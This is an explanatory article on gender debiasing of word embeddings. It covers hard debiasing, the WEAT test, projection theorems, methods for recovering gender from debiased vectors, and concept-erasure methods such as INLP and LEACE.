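# Embedding-based debiasing and the differences in word use that it misses

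## Word vectors, word counts and what debiasing changes

Embedding-based debiasing is a family of methods for altering embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent words in language software, so that words such as "nurse" or "engineer" are no longer associated more with one social group than another. A program computes embeddings from a large body of text, called a corpus, and they reflect differences in how people write about women and men. The best-known debiasing method, from 2016, removes the part of each chosen word's vector that points along a "gender direction", after which the word scores zero on the usual measure of bias. The word may still appear far more often in text about women than in text about men, because the method doesn't change the text.

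### How a program turns contexts into vectors

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists proposed this "distributional hypothesis" in the 1950s, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice and has seen spinach and chard described the same way, will guess that it is a leafy green.

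The simplest way to put this into numbers is to count. A program goes to every occurrence of a word, looks at the four words on either side, and tallies them. In the Wikipedia corpus that Jurafsky and Martin use, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice. For "digital" the figures are 5 and 1,670, and for "information" 5 and 3,325. Each row of counts is a vector, and the standard way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

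$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product); the bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. On the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Frequent words have longer vectors, so the division by length is meant to allow meanings to be compared regardless of frequency. It deliberately removes much of the information about how often a word occurs, which matters a good deal for debiasing.

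Practical systems use shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a program learns instead of counting. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, does this by training a classifier to tell whether one word really occurs near another. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", the pair apricot/jam is a true example, and the program makes up false ones by pairing "apricot" with random words such as "Tolstoy". It scores each pair by the dot product of the two vectors, converts the score into a probability, and moves the vector for "apricot" slightly closer to the one for "jam" and further from the one for "Tolstoy". After many millions of these adjustments, it discards the classifier and keeps the vectors. GloVe, the other widely used method of that generation, fits its vectors to co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus.

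The individual numbers in a learned vector have no clear meaning, so researchers look for a direction that represents gender. If $g$ is a vector of length one, the projection of a word $w$ onto it is $w \cdot g$, which measures how far the word's vector extends in that direction. When the word's vector also has length one, this projection equals its cosine with $g$. A word is geometrically neutral if its projection onto the gender direction is close to zero.

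Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Newer models compute a separate vector for each occurrence. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current model, in which a neural network computes a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) using all the other tokens in the passage as context. The model then averages these vectors and scales the result to 3,072 numbers that represent the whole text. The paper lists retrieval, clustering, classification and ranking as uses. The company's post announcing the model, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), says embeddings "power experiences in many Google products". Smaller services rely on them too. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search*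 (2026) describes a recommender that starts from one item in a catalogue and suggests the others whose vectors have the highest cosine with that item's vector.

In such a ranking, a slight bias in a vector can change the order of the results. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, imagined a search for computer science doctoral students at a university whose student pages differ only in the students' names. If "John" is closer than "Mary" to computing terms, the search engine will rank John's page above Mary's. This example explains why they wanted to correct the vectors themselves. Their method edits a fixed table with one entry per word. A model that computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence has no single entry to correct, so results about the 2016 method do not automatically apply to it.

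### Two kinds of association

"Wrote" and "book" often occur close together, as in "she wrote a book". Jurafsky and Martin call this a first-order association. "Wrote" and "said" seldom occur side by side, but they have a second-order association because they often occur in similar contexts, such as after a person's name.

The cosine between two learned vectors is mainly a second-order measure, which means it reflects the context words that two words share. It can therefore mix gender with subject matter. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "nurse" and "she". Their vectors are similar partly because both words occur near "woman" and "girl", which is what one would want to measure, but also because both occur near "midwife" and "matron", which bring in the subject of hospitals and schools. Rekabsaz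 and colleagues also found that the five context words contributing most to the male lean of "CEO" in English Wikipedia included "billionaire" and "banker", neither of which names a gender. Someone who has only the embedding cannot separate the two sources. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) points out that a measured bias may come from words that occur together or from indirect links through other words.

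Bolukbasi and colleagues saw an advantage in embeddings capturing second-order associations. They observed that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. A naive count would make "nurse" a more male word than "quarterback", whereas the vectors place it nearer to "female". The warning is fair, but it concerns a single phrase, and a broader count can give the opposite result. Rekabsaz and colleagues estimated how often each occupation occurs within five words of any term on a list of gendered words. By that first-order measure, "nurse" was associated with women, and more strongly than by cosine similarity.

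### The 2016 procedure, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a word2vec embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. They scaled every vector to length one and ran most of their experiments on 26,377 common lower-case terms. Before any correction, the occupations nearest to "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé.

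The researchers began by choosing ten definitional pairs, words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. Three are pairs of pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), two come from the family (mother/father and daughter/son) and one consists of first names (Mary/John). The other four are female/male, woman/man, girl/boy and gal/guy. They used several pairs because single pairs are noisy. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and tested whether each one lay nearer to the correct member of a pair. This was true of 92% of the words with she/he, but only 75% with Mary/John.

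The ten differences (she minus he, woman minus man, and so on) do not point in exactly the same direction. To find what they share, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, whereas for ten random vectors the share declines only gradually from one direction to the next. The team took this direction as the gender direction, $g$.

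Bolukbasi and colleagues next had to decide which words should be neutral. Listing the exceptions was quicker, so they used dictionary definitions to choose 218 words that are gendered by meaning, then trained a classifier on that list to find more among the three million terms. This gave 6,449 gendered words, and they treated every other word as neutral. On words held back from training, the classifier had an F-score of 0.63, where 1 would mean that it found every gendered word and raised no false alarms, so a fair number of words are in the wrong class. No calculation can settle this choice, which the researchers call partly subjective. They give "beard" and "rabbi" as awkward cases and advise users to adapt the list to their own application.

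With a direction $g$ and a set $N$ of neutral words in hand, they could score the embedding as a whole:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} \left|\cos(w, g)\right|^c$$

The formula averages the size of each word's lean and ignores its sign, so a female lean in one word cannot cancel a male lean in another. A lower exponent $c$ makes the measure stricter. At $c = 1$ a lean counts in proportion to its size, and at $c = 0$ any lean counts in full. The score for 327 occupation words at $c = 1$ was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took to show that many of the words have a substantial gender component. That average is modest, since two random directions in a 300-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. The striking cases are the words with the most extreme leans.

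The correction itself, which they call neutralising, takes one line. For each neutral word the program subtracts the projection onto $g$ and scales what remains back to length one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\left\|\,w - (w \cdot g)\,g\,\right\|}$$

Every neutral word then has a projection of exactly zero, and so the direct-bias score is zero as well.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows why a fifth step is necessary. The first number is the gender direction, with positive values on the female side. Let "she" be (0.60, 0.80), "he" (−0.28, 0.96) and "nurse" (0.28, 0.96). "Nurse" starts with a cosine of 0.94 with "she" and 0.84 with "he". Neutralising moves "nurse" to (0, 1). Its projection on the gender direction is now zero, but its cosine with "she" has dropped to 0.80 and its cosine with "he" has risen to 0.96. "Nurse" is now closer to "he" than to "she"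 because "she" and "he" also differ in the second number, which the subtraction does not change.

Equalising deals with this. For each gendered pair the program averages the two vectors, removes the gender component from the average to get a vector $\nu$, and then places the two words at equal distances on either side of it:

$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

In the example, "she" becomes (0.47, 0.88) and "he" becomes (−0.47, 0.88), and "nurse" has a cosine of 0.88 with both. Equalising also erases real differences within a pair. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation, a sense that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that gives up some of the correction to stay closer to the original vectors, but it removed fewer stereotypes. The full version, with neutralising and equalising, is called hard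 debiasing.

To test hard debiasing, the researchers generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. A majority of workers judged 19% of the analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after debiasing. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the original embedding gave "nurse" and the debiased one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed, so the vectors were still generally useful.

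The paper gave less evidence on what it calls indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". After debiasing, the occupations nearest the softball end included "infielder" and "major leaguer", and "receptionist" had moved down the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this a promising qualitative improvement but admitted that they had no ground truth to measure it against. Other researchers later recovered gender from debiased vectors.

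### The Word Embedding Association Test

Debiasing studies also rely heavily on a second score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which doesn't use a gender direction. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

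The test needs four lists. Two of them hold target words: $X$ might be programmer, engineer and scientist, and $Y$ nurse, teacher and librarian. The other two hold attribute words: $A$ might be man and male, and $B$ woman and female. For a single word $w$ the association score is its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

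The test statistic adds up these scores over one target list and subtracts the total for the other. With $s(w)$ as shorthand for the score above, it is

$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size, which is the difference between the two lists' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words. Using GloVe vectors from a large web crawl, they found an effect size of 1.81 for men's and women's names against career and family words, with a p-value of about 0.001. For mathematics and arts words against male and female terms, the effect size was 1.06 and the p-value was 0.018.

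To compute the p-value, the program pools all the target words, divides them into two lists of equal size in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one. (The paper's prose describes this as a shuffle of the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets.) With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 possible divisions. A small p-value means that the real grouping, here men's names and women's names, separates the scores better than almost any arbitrary grouping of the same sixteen words. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" of the test are words, not people. The p-value also does not account for chance variation in training. Jurafsky and Martin note that word2vec can produce different vectors from the same corpus because it starts from random numbers.

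*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that a large effect size does not guarantee a significant result, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) adds that a measured effect may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be arranged in the space. A WEAT score near zero is even weaker evidence that any particular word is neutral, because the statistic sums over a list, so a word that leans towards women can offset one that leans towards men. The direct-bias score prevents this by using absolute values.

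### Four quantities under one name

Writers on this subject use "bias" for at least four things that can be measured separately. The 2016 and 2017 procedures both work on the similarity between a word's vector and the vectors of gendered words. For "nurse", this similarity is the projection of its vector onto $g$, or its average cosine with the vectors of "she", "woman" and the other gendered words.

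Co-occurrence with gendered words is a property of the corpus, such as how often "nurse" appears within a few words of "she" or "he". Measuring it requires only a text and a chosen maximum distance between the words, not an embedding. The count also depends on which gendered words are included, as the case of "male nurse" shows.

A word may also differ in use, meaning that it occurs more often in text about women than in text about men, or the reverse. Measuring this difference requires first sorting the texts by the people they describe. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia, where "husband" appears significantly more often in articles about women and "baseball" in articles about men. A word's difference in use can easily diverge from its co-occurrence with gendered words. An article about a man may mention that his wife is a nurse and that she works nights, which puts "nurse"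 near "she" in a text about a man. An article about a woman may mention "baseball" in a paragraph with no pronouns.

Another quantity is the group's real share in the world, such as the proportion of nurses who are women. Rekabsaz and colleagues give this proportion as 90% in the United States. The figure comes from labour statistics and cannot be determined from a corpus.

People often treat these as the same thing because they are often correlated. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender association of 50 occupation words, measured by cosine, with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. Rekabsaz and colleagues ran a similar comparison on vectors from Wikipedia and found weaker correlations. With word2vec vectors and a list of 40 occupations, the rank correlation with women's real share was 0.55 for a cosine measure and 0.66 for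 their co-occurrence measure. They describe the advantage of co-occurrence as consistent across all the kinds of vector they tried, but in their own results for GloVe vectors and the same 40 occupations, cosine did slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.56.

The comparison also relies on the assumption, which Rekabsaz and colleagues state, that the gender balance in a corpus reflects the gender balance in the world. If newspapers write about male nurses disproportionately often, a measure could describe the newspapers perfectly and still correlate poorly with labour statistics. A good match with employment figures is therefore only indirect evidence that a measure describes the text well.

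All these correlations come from embeddings that have not been debiased. Hard debiasing sets the projections of "nurse", "carpenter", "librarian" and every other occupation on the neutral list to zero, so the scores no longer rank the occupations. It doesn't change the proportion of women among nurses or any sentence in the corpus. What can we then infer from a vector similarity of zero about co-occurrence, about how a word is used in text on women and men, and about the world?

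## What a debiased vector guarantees, and what can still be recovered from it

After hard debiasing, a neutral word scores zero on the gender direction because the subtraction allows no other result. With $g$ of length one,

$$(w - (w \cdot g)\,g)\cdot g = w \cdot g - (w \cdot g)(g \cdot g) = 0$$

The same algebra holds for any direction of length one, even a random one, and for any word in any corpus. A zero therefore confirms that the program did the subtraction, but gives no information about the text or the vector's other 299 dimensions. To find out whether the vector still encodes gender, an auditor needs a proof about something other than the score, or a test that uses the part of the vector the subtraction didn't change.

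### The debiasing theorem

The best argument that projection achieves more than a zero bias score is a proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019). In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, they show that under certain conditions projection is equivalent to training the embedding on an unbiased corpus.

Their proof treats word2vec and GloVe as ways of compressing a large table $M$, with a row and a column for every word, whose cells record how strongly two words co-occur. For GloVe a cell holds the log of the co-occurrence count. For word2vec it holds the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts, minus a constant. Training amounts to finding two short vectors for each word, a word vector $w$ and a context vector $\tilde{w}$, whose dot products reproduce the cells:

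$$M_{w,x} = w \cdot \tilde{x}$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a set $S$ of word pairs, such as man/woman, if $M_{w,x} = M_{w,y}$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $S$. When the cells of $M$ contain PMI values, "nurse" is unbiased with respect to man/woman if it is as likely to occur near an instance of "man" as near an instance of "woman". The definition does not distinguish stereotypes from meaning, so "queen" also counts as biased.

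By the formula above, $w$ is unbiased exactly when $w \cdot (\tilde{x} - \tilde{y}) = 0$ for every pair. If the vectors reproduce the table without error, each context vector is its word vector times the same constant $\lambda$, so $\tilde{x} - \tilde{y} = \lambda(x - y)$. Projection makes the debiased vector $w_d$ perpendicular to every difference $x - y$, so $w_d \cdot (\tilde{x} - \tilde{y}) = 0$ and $w_d$ is unbiased. A table rebuilt from the debiased vectors therefore has the same value for "man" and "woman" in every debiased word's row.

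This is a real guarantee, and it concerns co-occurrence as well as geometry. Its conditions are strict, however:

- The vectors must reproduce the table exactly, which a few hundred numbers per word will not do for a large vocabulary.
- Nobody may scale the vectors to length one beforehand, because the scaled vectors may no longer reproduce the table.
- The program must remove the full span of the pair differences, meaning every direction that some combination of them can produce.
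- The result covers only the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to man/woman may still be biased with respect to policeman/policewoman.

Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it does not meet these conditions. They scaled every vector to length one and removed only the main direction that the ten differences share. The theorem therefore supports a different version of projection from the one in common use.

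Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem equalises only the cells for the listed words. The cells that link "nurse" to "ward" or "midwife" change only to the extent that the context vectors of "ward" and "midwife" point along the removed directions. The unbiased corpus is also hypothetical.

The guarantee also depends on the program debiasing the right words. The program leaves alone the words on a list of gendered words, which the 2016 team produced with a classifier. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but lacked "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, 80.0% of the stereotyped ones survived debiasing with the 2016 list, but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, such as king/queen, did.

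Their own rule doesn't require such a list. It compares a word's projection on a gender direction, computed from pairs like man/woman, with its projection on a stereotype direction, computed from pairs like doctor/midwife, and debiases the word only if the stereotype projection is larger. With this rule and the same subtraction, 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones survived.

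### Training a neutral embedding from the start

The reliance on a separate classifier also troubled Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. They added that some fields, such as medicine and social science, need the gender information that hard debiasing throws away. Their gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) reserves the last number of each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the rest. A user who wants neutral vectors can drop that number. During training, the program minimises

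$$J = J_G + 0.8\,J_D + 0.8\,J_E$$

$J_G$ is GloVe's usual objective. $J_D$ pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the reserved coordinate. $J_E$ is the sum, over all neutral words, of the squared projection of the rest of the word's vector onto the gender direction. The program re-estimates that direction at the start of every pass through the data.

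$J_E$ is a penalty that training trades off against the fit to the co-occurrence counts, so it doesn't force any projection to zero. Zhao and colleagues measured the projections of occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their average size was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing.

GN-GloVe did better at preserving gender in words that are gendered by definition. One test used each embedding to pick the pair most like he/she from four candidates, such as waiter/waitress, doctor/nurse, dog/cat and cup/lid. GN-GloVe picked the pair that is gendered by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe. On 40 questions built from pairs not used to train GN-GloVe, it scored 75%, hard-debiased GloVe 25% and ordinary GloVe 57.5%.

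### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both kinds of vector for leftover gender. They began by observing that removing the gender direction hardly changes the similarity between two neutral words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50, and each has a projection of 0.30 on the gender direction. The subtraction takes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 off their dot product, and after rescaling their cosine is 0.45. The two words are still close to each other even though both have moved away from "she".

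Gonen and Goldberg labeled each word male or female according to its projection on he − she in the original embedding. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", leaving 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. Then they tried several ways to recover the labels from the debiased vectors.

In one test, the researchers used k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by closeness without seeing any labels. They used it to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups, then checked whether the groups matched the labels. In another test, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that in this version can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted the male-labelled words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's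 original gender lean.

| Test | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours and original lean, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours and original lean, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

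Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the WEAT experiments, using first names because the debiasing methods handle explicit words such as "girl" and "brother" well. After hard debiasing, men's and women's names still differed significantly in their association with career and family words (p-value of 0 to the precision given), mathematics and arts words (0.00016), and science and arts words (0.0467). With GN-GloVe, all three p-values were below 0.01.

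The debiased vectors retain most of the information about which side of the original gender direction a word was on. These experiments do not measure how people use the words, because the labels come from the original embedding and not from counts in text. If the original embedding placed a word on the female side because of its subject matter, the word is labeled female, and a classifier that predicts that label is counted as correct.

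The choice of words also makes the task easier. The two clustering lists start with words like "petite", "breastfeeding", "burly" and "training_camp", and even the lowest entries include "sew" and "knee_surgery". Many of these words belong to obvious topics such as clothing, parenthood and sport, so a classifier that had learned to recognise topics would do well. We can learn little about words with a mild lean from the accuracy on such extreme ones.

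Gonen and Goldberg's practical concern holds whichever explanation is right. They describe a program that screens résumés and learns from biased past decisions to favour some male-labelled words. If male-labelled words still lie close together after debiasing, the program will favour the others too, even without "he" or "she" in its input.

### Would more word pairs solve the problem?

The theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues covers only the listed pairs. They suggest that the words may still cluster because debiasing against a handful of pairs does not erase every trace of gender. If they are right, removing more directions should reduce the clustering.

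Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried this on word2vec, GloVe and FastText, another embedding with one fixed vector per word. They computed the principal components of the pair differences and subtracted them one after another. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance and the first ten for more than 93%. Subtracting the first brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, while subtracting any other component alone barely changed it.

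Kresin and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that direct bias has few dimensions. But the first component is the standard gender direction, so removing it necessarily makes the direct-bias score collapse. The collapse is therefore little evidence of where else gender might be encoded.

The WEAT score, by contrast, fell slowly and irregularly as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, sometimes rising again, and the pattern varied between embeddings. The vectors also moved steadily further from their original positions, and words kept fewer of their old neighbours. Removing the full span of the differences, as the debiasing theorem requires, therefore makes the vectors somewhat less useful. The experiment does not test the theorem under its own conditions, though, because Kresin and colleagues first scaled all the vectors to length one.

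WEAT is also an unreliable measure of the gender association that remains after debiasing. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a word can be unbiased by their definition and still get a non-zero WEAT score when the two attribute words differ in frequency, and therefore in vector length. With a single word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities. The choice of attribute words can also reverse the result. They found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when the attributes were "man" and "woman". A non-zero WEAT score may therefore reflect remaining gender association, word frequencies or the choice of words.

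First names can be used to check a debiased embedding without relying on a list of gendered pairs. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) used a program to cluster names from United States Social Security records by their vectors alone, then find ordinary words unusually close to each cluster. In the 2016 team's debiased embedding, the clusters still differed strongly in their share of women's names. But the most gendered clusters had far fewer significant associations with ordinary words, so debiasing had weakened the links between names and other words.

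Swinger and colleagues also asked whether removing names from a document would be enough to hide gender and race. In the ordinary word2vec embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A job applicant's college sport could therefore act as a proxy for gender or race and affect how well the application matches a job for no professional reason. They examined 2,713 combinations of this kind, each made of four small sets of words, and 99% showed the associations expected from the names. The figures for two other embeddings were 98% and 97%. None of these embeddings had been debiased, so the results show how common such proxies are before debiasing but not how many remain afterward.

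### Guarding against linear classifiers

A program can learn which directions to remove, instead of relying on gendered pairs chosen by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. INLP starts with words labeled by gender and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the words' vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so it uses only the part of the vector that points along its weights. INLP subtracts that part from every vector, so the classifier can no longer tell the labels apart. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier can beat guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues call the result "linearly guarded".

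"Null It Out" applied INLP to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male, 7,500 female and 7,500 neutral words. Like Gonen and Goldberg, it took the labels from the embedding's own he − she direction. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten learned directions with the ten pair differences from the 2016 paper. Removing the learned directions reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the pair differences left it at 80.7%. This comes close to testing the reply by Ethayarajh and colleagues, because removing all ten differences removes their full span. The result supports the reply in one respect, since the ten pairs evidently miss a great deal. But a longer list of pairs may not fix this, because Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that are hard for people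 to imagine.

INLP changed the results of several of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The overlap between k-means clusters and gender labels fell from 100% to 0.31%, where zero means that the two are unrelated. The three WEAT tests on names were no longer significant. But a profession's neighbours still reflected its original gender lean, with a correlation of 0.734, down from 0.852. A small nonlinear neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. An SVM of the kind that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so an audit that used only the SVM would have missed the remaining gender information.

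Ravfogel and colleagues used trained classifiers to show that INLP had worked. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed that linear guarding holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every group, or equivalently, when no number in the vector covaries with the group label.

A linear model's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. The penalties normally used to train classifiers are convex, so the average penalty over a group is never lower than the penalty at the group's average output. A linear model therefore can't achieve a lower average penalty than it would if every word sat at its group's average. If the groups' averages coincide, the model can do no better than give the same answer for every word.

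LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets this condition with one formula:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the group averages equal. Among corrections of this form that achieve linear guarding, LEACE changes the vectors least in average squared distance.

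People often summarise this guarantee as "no linear classifier can recover gender". It means that logistic regression, a linear SVM or the final layer of a neural network cannot use the gender label when applied directly to the corrected vectors and trained in the usual way.

An invented example shows what the guarantee does not rule out. Suppose that each vector has only one number left, and that female-labelled words sit at −2 and 2 and male-labelled words at −1 and 1, in equal numbers. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression cannot use the number to tell them apart. A classifier that squares the number first will separate them perfectly. Even a threshold at 1.5 classifies three-quarters of the words correctly, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex penalty.

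The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fully trained linear probe scores exactly at chance on those data by construction, so the score is not evidence about new data. A zero on the gender direction has the same problem. Testing the probe on held-out words is more informative, but only about the kind of probe the auditor tried.

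LEACE's guarantee applies only to the label the user supplies. If the labels come from the he − she direction, the guarantee covers the words' original lean in the embedding, but not a different label, such as whether a word occurs more often in text about women.

### How many directions carry gender?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, while LEACE needs to remove only one when there are two groups. These findings can both be right because the methods choose directions differently. INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which does not generally point along the line between the two group averages. The averages still differ afterward, so the next classifier can use the remaining difference. Removing the direction of that line makes the averages equal in one step. The number of INLP rounds is therefore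 a poor measure of how widely gender is spread.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirms this in practice. A single projection along the line between the averages hid gender from a linear classifier about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. But INLP got better WEAT scores, so its extra rounds affected something that a linear classifier does not detect.

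The same dependence on method appears with images, where there is also evidence on race and age. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, took photographs of faces and computed their vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. They compared an earlier method, which replaces the 100 most predictive of the 512 numbers with neutral values, with the removal of directions learned by INLP. They then trained linear probes on the results:

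| Attribute | Original | 100 numbers replaced | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Replacing a fifth of the vector or removing one learned direction barely affected the probes. Removing ten directions eliminated most of the signal, but it also affected attributes that nobody had set out to hide. Removing ten directions for age lowered the accuracy for race to 30.8% and for gender to 55.5%.

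### Guarded overall, readable within a profession

Even when no linear classifier can predict gender across a whole collection of biographies, a classifier can still tell women from men among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this, and in their work on biographies they trained the classifier for each round of debiasing on a single profession. A later proof by He and colleagues shows that if gender and profession are associated, no correction can make the average vectors of women and men equal both overall and within each profession, unless it also removes the linear information about profession.

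The reason is visible in a small invented case. Take equal numbers of nurses and engineers, where women are 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers. Each person's vector has one number for profession (1 for nurses, −1 for engineers) and one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men). The average woman is at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1). LEACE removes the direction that joins these two points, which leaves one usable number, profession minus 0.6 times gender:

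| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Engineers | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The corrected values now average zero for both women and men, so the guarantee holds. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell the person's gender from the corrected value. Because most of the women are nurses, the correction had to shift women and men apart within each profession to equalize the averages while still separating the professions.

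He and colleagues found this effect in real data, though in images rather than words. Using 19,237 chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a chest tube was present while preserving the diagnosis of collapsed lung. The two are strongly associated: a tube appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung and in 170 of the other 16,041. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the vectors guessed the presence of a tube less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The vectors would have passed a standard audit, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

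In a second set of experiments, on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the gap between the overall audit and the within-group audit grew with the strength of the association. He and colleagues also offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group but gives up the overall guarantee.

### Erasure that also stops nonlinear classifiers

Giving the two groups equal averages does not stop a classifier that uses squares or curved boundaries from recovering gender. To stop it, the two groups' vectors must have the same distribution. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that brings the distributions together, and they measure the remaining mismatch with a distance that is zero only if the two are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the gender information but also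 more of everything else. One of their test sets has 21,996 GloVe word vectors, again labelled using the embedding's own gender direction, so success on it means hiding the words' original gender lean, as in Gonen and Goldberg's experiments.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the information gradually, so they can track how much usefulness the vectors lose with each gain in protection. Vectors from more capable models, which keep different kinds of information better separated, lost less usefulness for the same protection.

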